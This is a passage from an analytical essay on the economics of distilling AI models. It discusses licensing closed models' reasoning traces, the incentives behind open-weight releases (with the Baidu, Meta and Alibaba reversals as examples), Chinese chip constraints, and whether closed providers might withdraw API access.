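The provider's main objection is that it would be training its competitors and, through their open weights, perhaps its Chinese rivals too. A price high enough to compensate the provider may be more than any buyer can pay. Suppose a licence would save a start-up 30 million dollars in data and computing, but the free model it produced would cost the provider 50 million dollars in lost sales. Even if the model would save its users a total of 100 million dollars, the two companies couldn't agree on a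 price, because the start-up can't collect any of those savings from people who download the model for free. Sequoia suggests that the government could make licensing a condition of major federal AI contracts if no voluntary market develops.

Whether such a requirement would be worthwhile depends on how much better a closed teacher is than Kimi or another open-weight model. If the difference is small, Congress would be forcing providers to sell something that few developers need. A licence would also have to specify whether it included full reasoning traces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments suggest that traces would be worth more to a buyer than summaries, so a provider might reasonably charge more for them. Sales would also help show how valuable traces are, since developers with access to good open-weight teachers would have to decide how much to pay for the closed model's reasoning.

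### When an open release still pays

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its reasoning and use it to train a competitor. A developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning and then releases the weights gives some of the results to every rival, including closed ones. Other hosting companies can also sell access to the model without paying to train it. If a developer earns 100 million dollars a year from its API and other hosts take 60 million of that after an open release, it needs to gain at least 60 million elsewhere to make up for the loss, not counting the help it has given its competitors.

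Some companies can recover the money because free, good models make their other products more valuable. Nvidia sells chips, and cloud companies rent out the machines that run the models. Sequoia describes a less direct reward, in which the most widely used open models become the default base for other companies' products, tools and training data, giving their supplier influence over how those companies build with AI. An independent laboratory with no other business has to rely more on reputation, on customers who prefer to buy from the model's original developer, or on investors who expect one of these to pay off later.

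Releasing a model also helps rivals less when they already have a comparable teacher. It helps them most when the model is the best open-weight one, because they can't get its reasoning elsewhere. Developers are therefore likely to open their models when they are behind and to become more reluctant as they approach the frontier. This is only a rough expectation, because the strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and a company with the best open model may value the attention more than it fears the competition.

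Three reversals that Epoch AI described in April show how unstable these decisions are:

- Baidu moved from closed to open. It abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as one of its reasons. After DeepSeek gave R1 away, any closed Chinese model had to compete with a strong free one, so secrecy was worth less.
- Meta moved away from openness, then partly back. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer through public scrutiny and benefit from outside developers' improvements. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping its open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth model in favour of a closed one, and planned to keep its next generation closed, before the reports that it would eventually offer open versions.
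- Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, even though its Qwen models had become the most popular base for new open-model adaptations.

Alibaba is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that wide adoption pays for an open release. It has a large cloud business that could profit from free models, and its models are the most widely adopted, yet it seemed to find closed releases increasingly attractive. Epoch thinks openness depends on government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business incentives, any of which can change quickly. It doesn't attribute any of these changes in release policy to fear of distillation.

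The chip rule gives Chinese companies a new incentive to publish weights. Serving customers takes chips that a developer could use for training. If Moonshot publishes a model, an American cloud company can run it for American customers on its own machines, presumably without providing computing to Moonshot. Moonshot would reach those customers without using its own scarce chips, although it might earn nothing from them. The Chinese government could discourage publication, because it has reportedly discussed limits on foreign access that could cover unreleased models.

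### Whether closed providers will stop selling API access

A closed provider could go beyond hiding its models' reasoning and stop selling API access to its best models. Customers would then use them only inside the provider's own products, such as a coding assistant or an office program. The provider could limit each person to the amount of work a human might plausibly request, and the product could show a finished spreadsheet without the text the model wrote along the way. Lambert says providers will end up doing this if they come to see distillation as an extreme risk. Cheap Chinese models could also push them toward it by making API access less profitable.

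Distilling from such products at scale would be harder, but possible. A coding assistant still has to show its user the code it writes, and MiniMax mainly wanted agentic coding from Claude. Anthropic didn't say whether the campaigns it disclosed in February went through its API, its chat app or its coding product, Claude Code. If some went through the app or Claude Code, closing the API wouldn't have stopped them.

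The provider would lose a large API business. A company that makes hospital software, for example, might use Claude inside its own program to summarise doctors' notes. It couldn't ask its customers to copy patients' records into a separate Anthropic app, so it would buy another model. To keep those sales, Anthropic would have to build hospital software itself, and do the same for thousands of other specialised uses. It would also learn less about new uses, because API customers often think of them first.

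If a hypothetical provider earned 5 billion dollars a year in profit from its API, and withdrawing the API set rivals back by 3.6 months, each month of added lead would have to be worth about 1.4 billion dollars to make up for a year's lost profit. The 3.6 months is the added lag calculated earlier for a company that loses a twofold saving in computing when the frontier grows tenfold a year. That value might be plausible for a company that expects its models to speed up its own research. But if OpenAI withdrew its API and Google didn't, distillers and OpenAI's customers could both move to Gemini. OpenAI would lose all its API profit and gain much less than 3.6 months.

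This is one reason to believe Lambert's claim that no leading laboratory will risk giving up its API any time soon. Providers are more likely to restrict individual models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or to offer a new model only in their own products for some months before selling it through the API.

A complete withdrawal by closed providers could help open-weight developers commercially, even though those developers could no longer train on the closed models' outputs. Companies that need a model inside their own software would have few alternatives to open-weight models, whose developers would face less competition from better models. The closed providers would protect their lead in ability but give up much of the market in which it earns them money.
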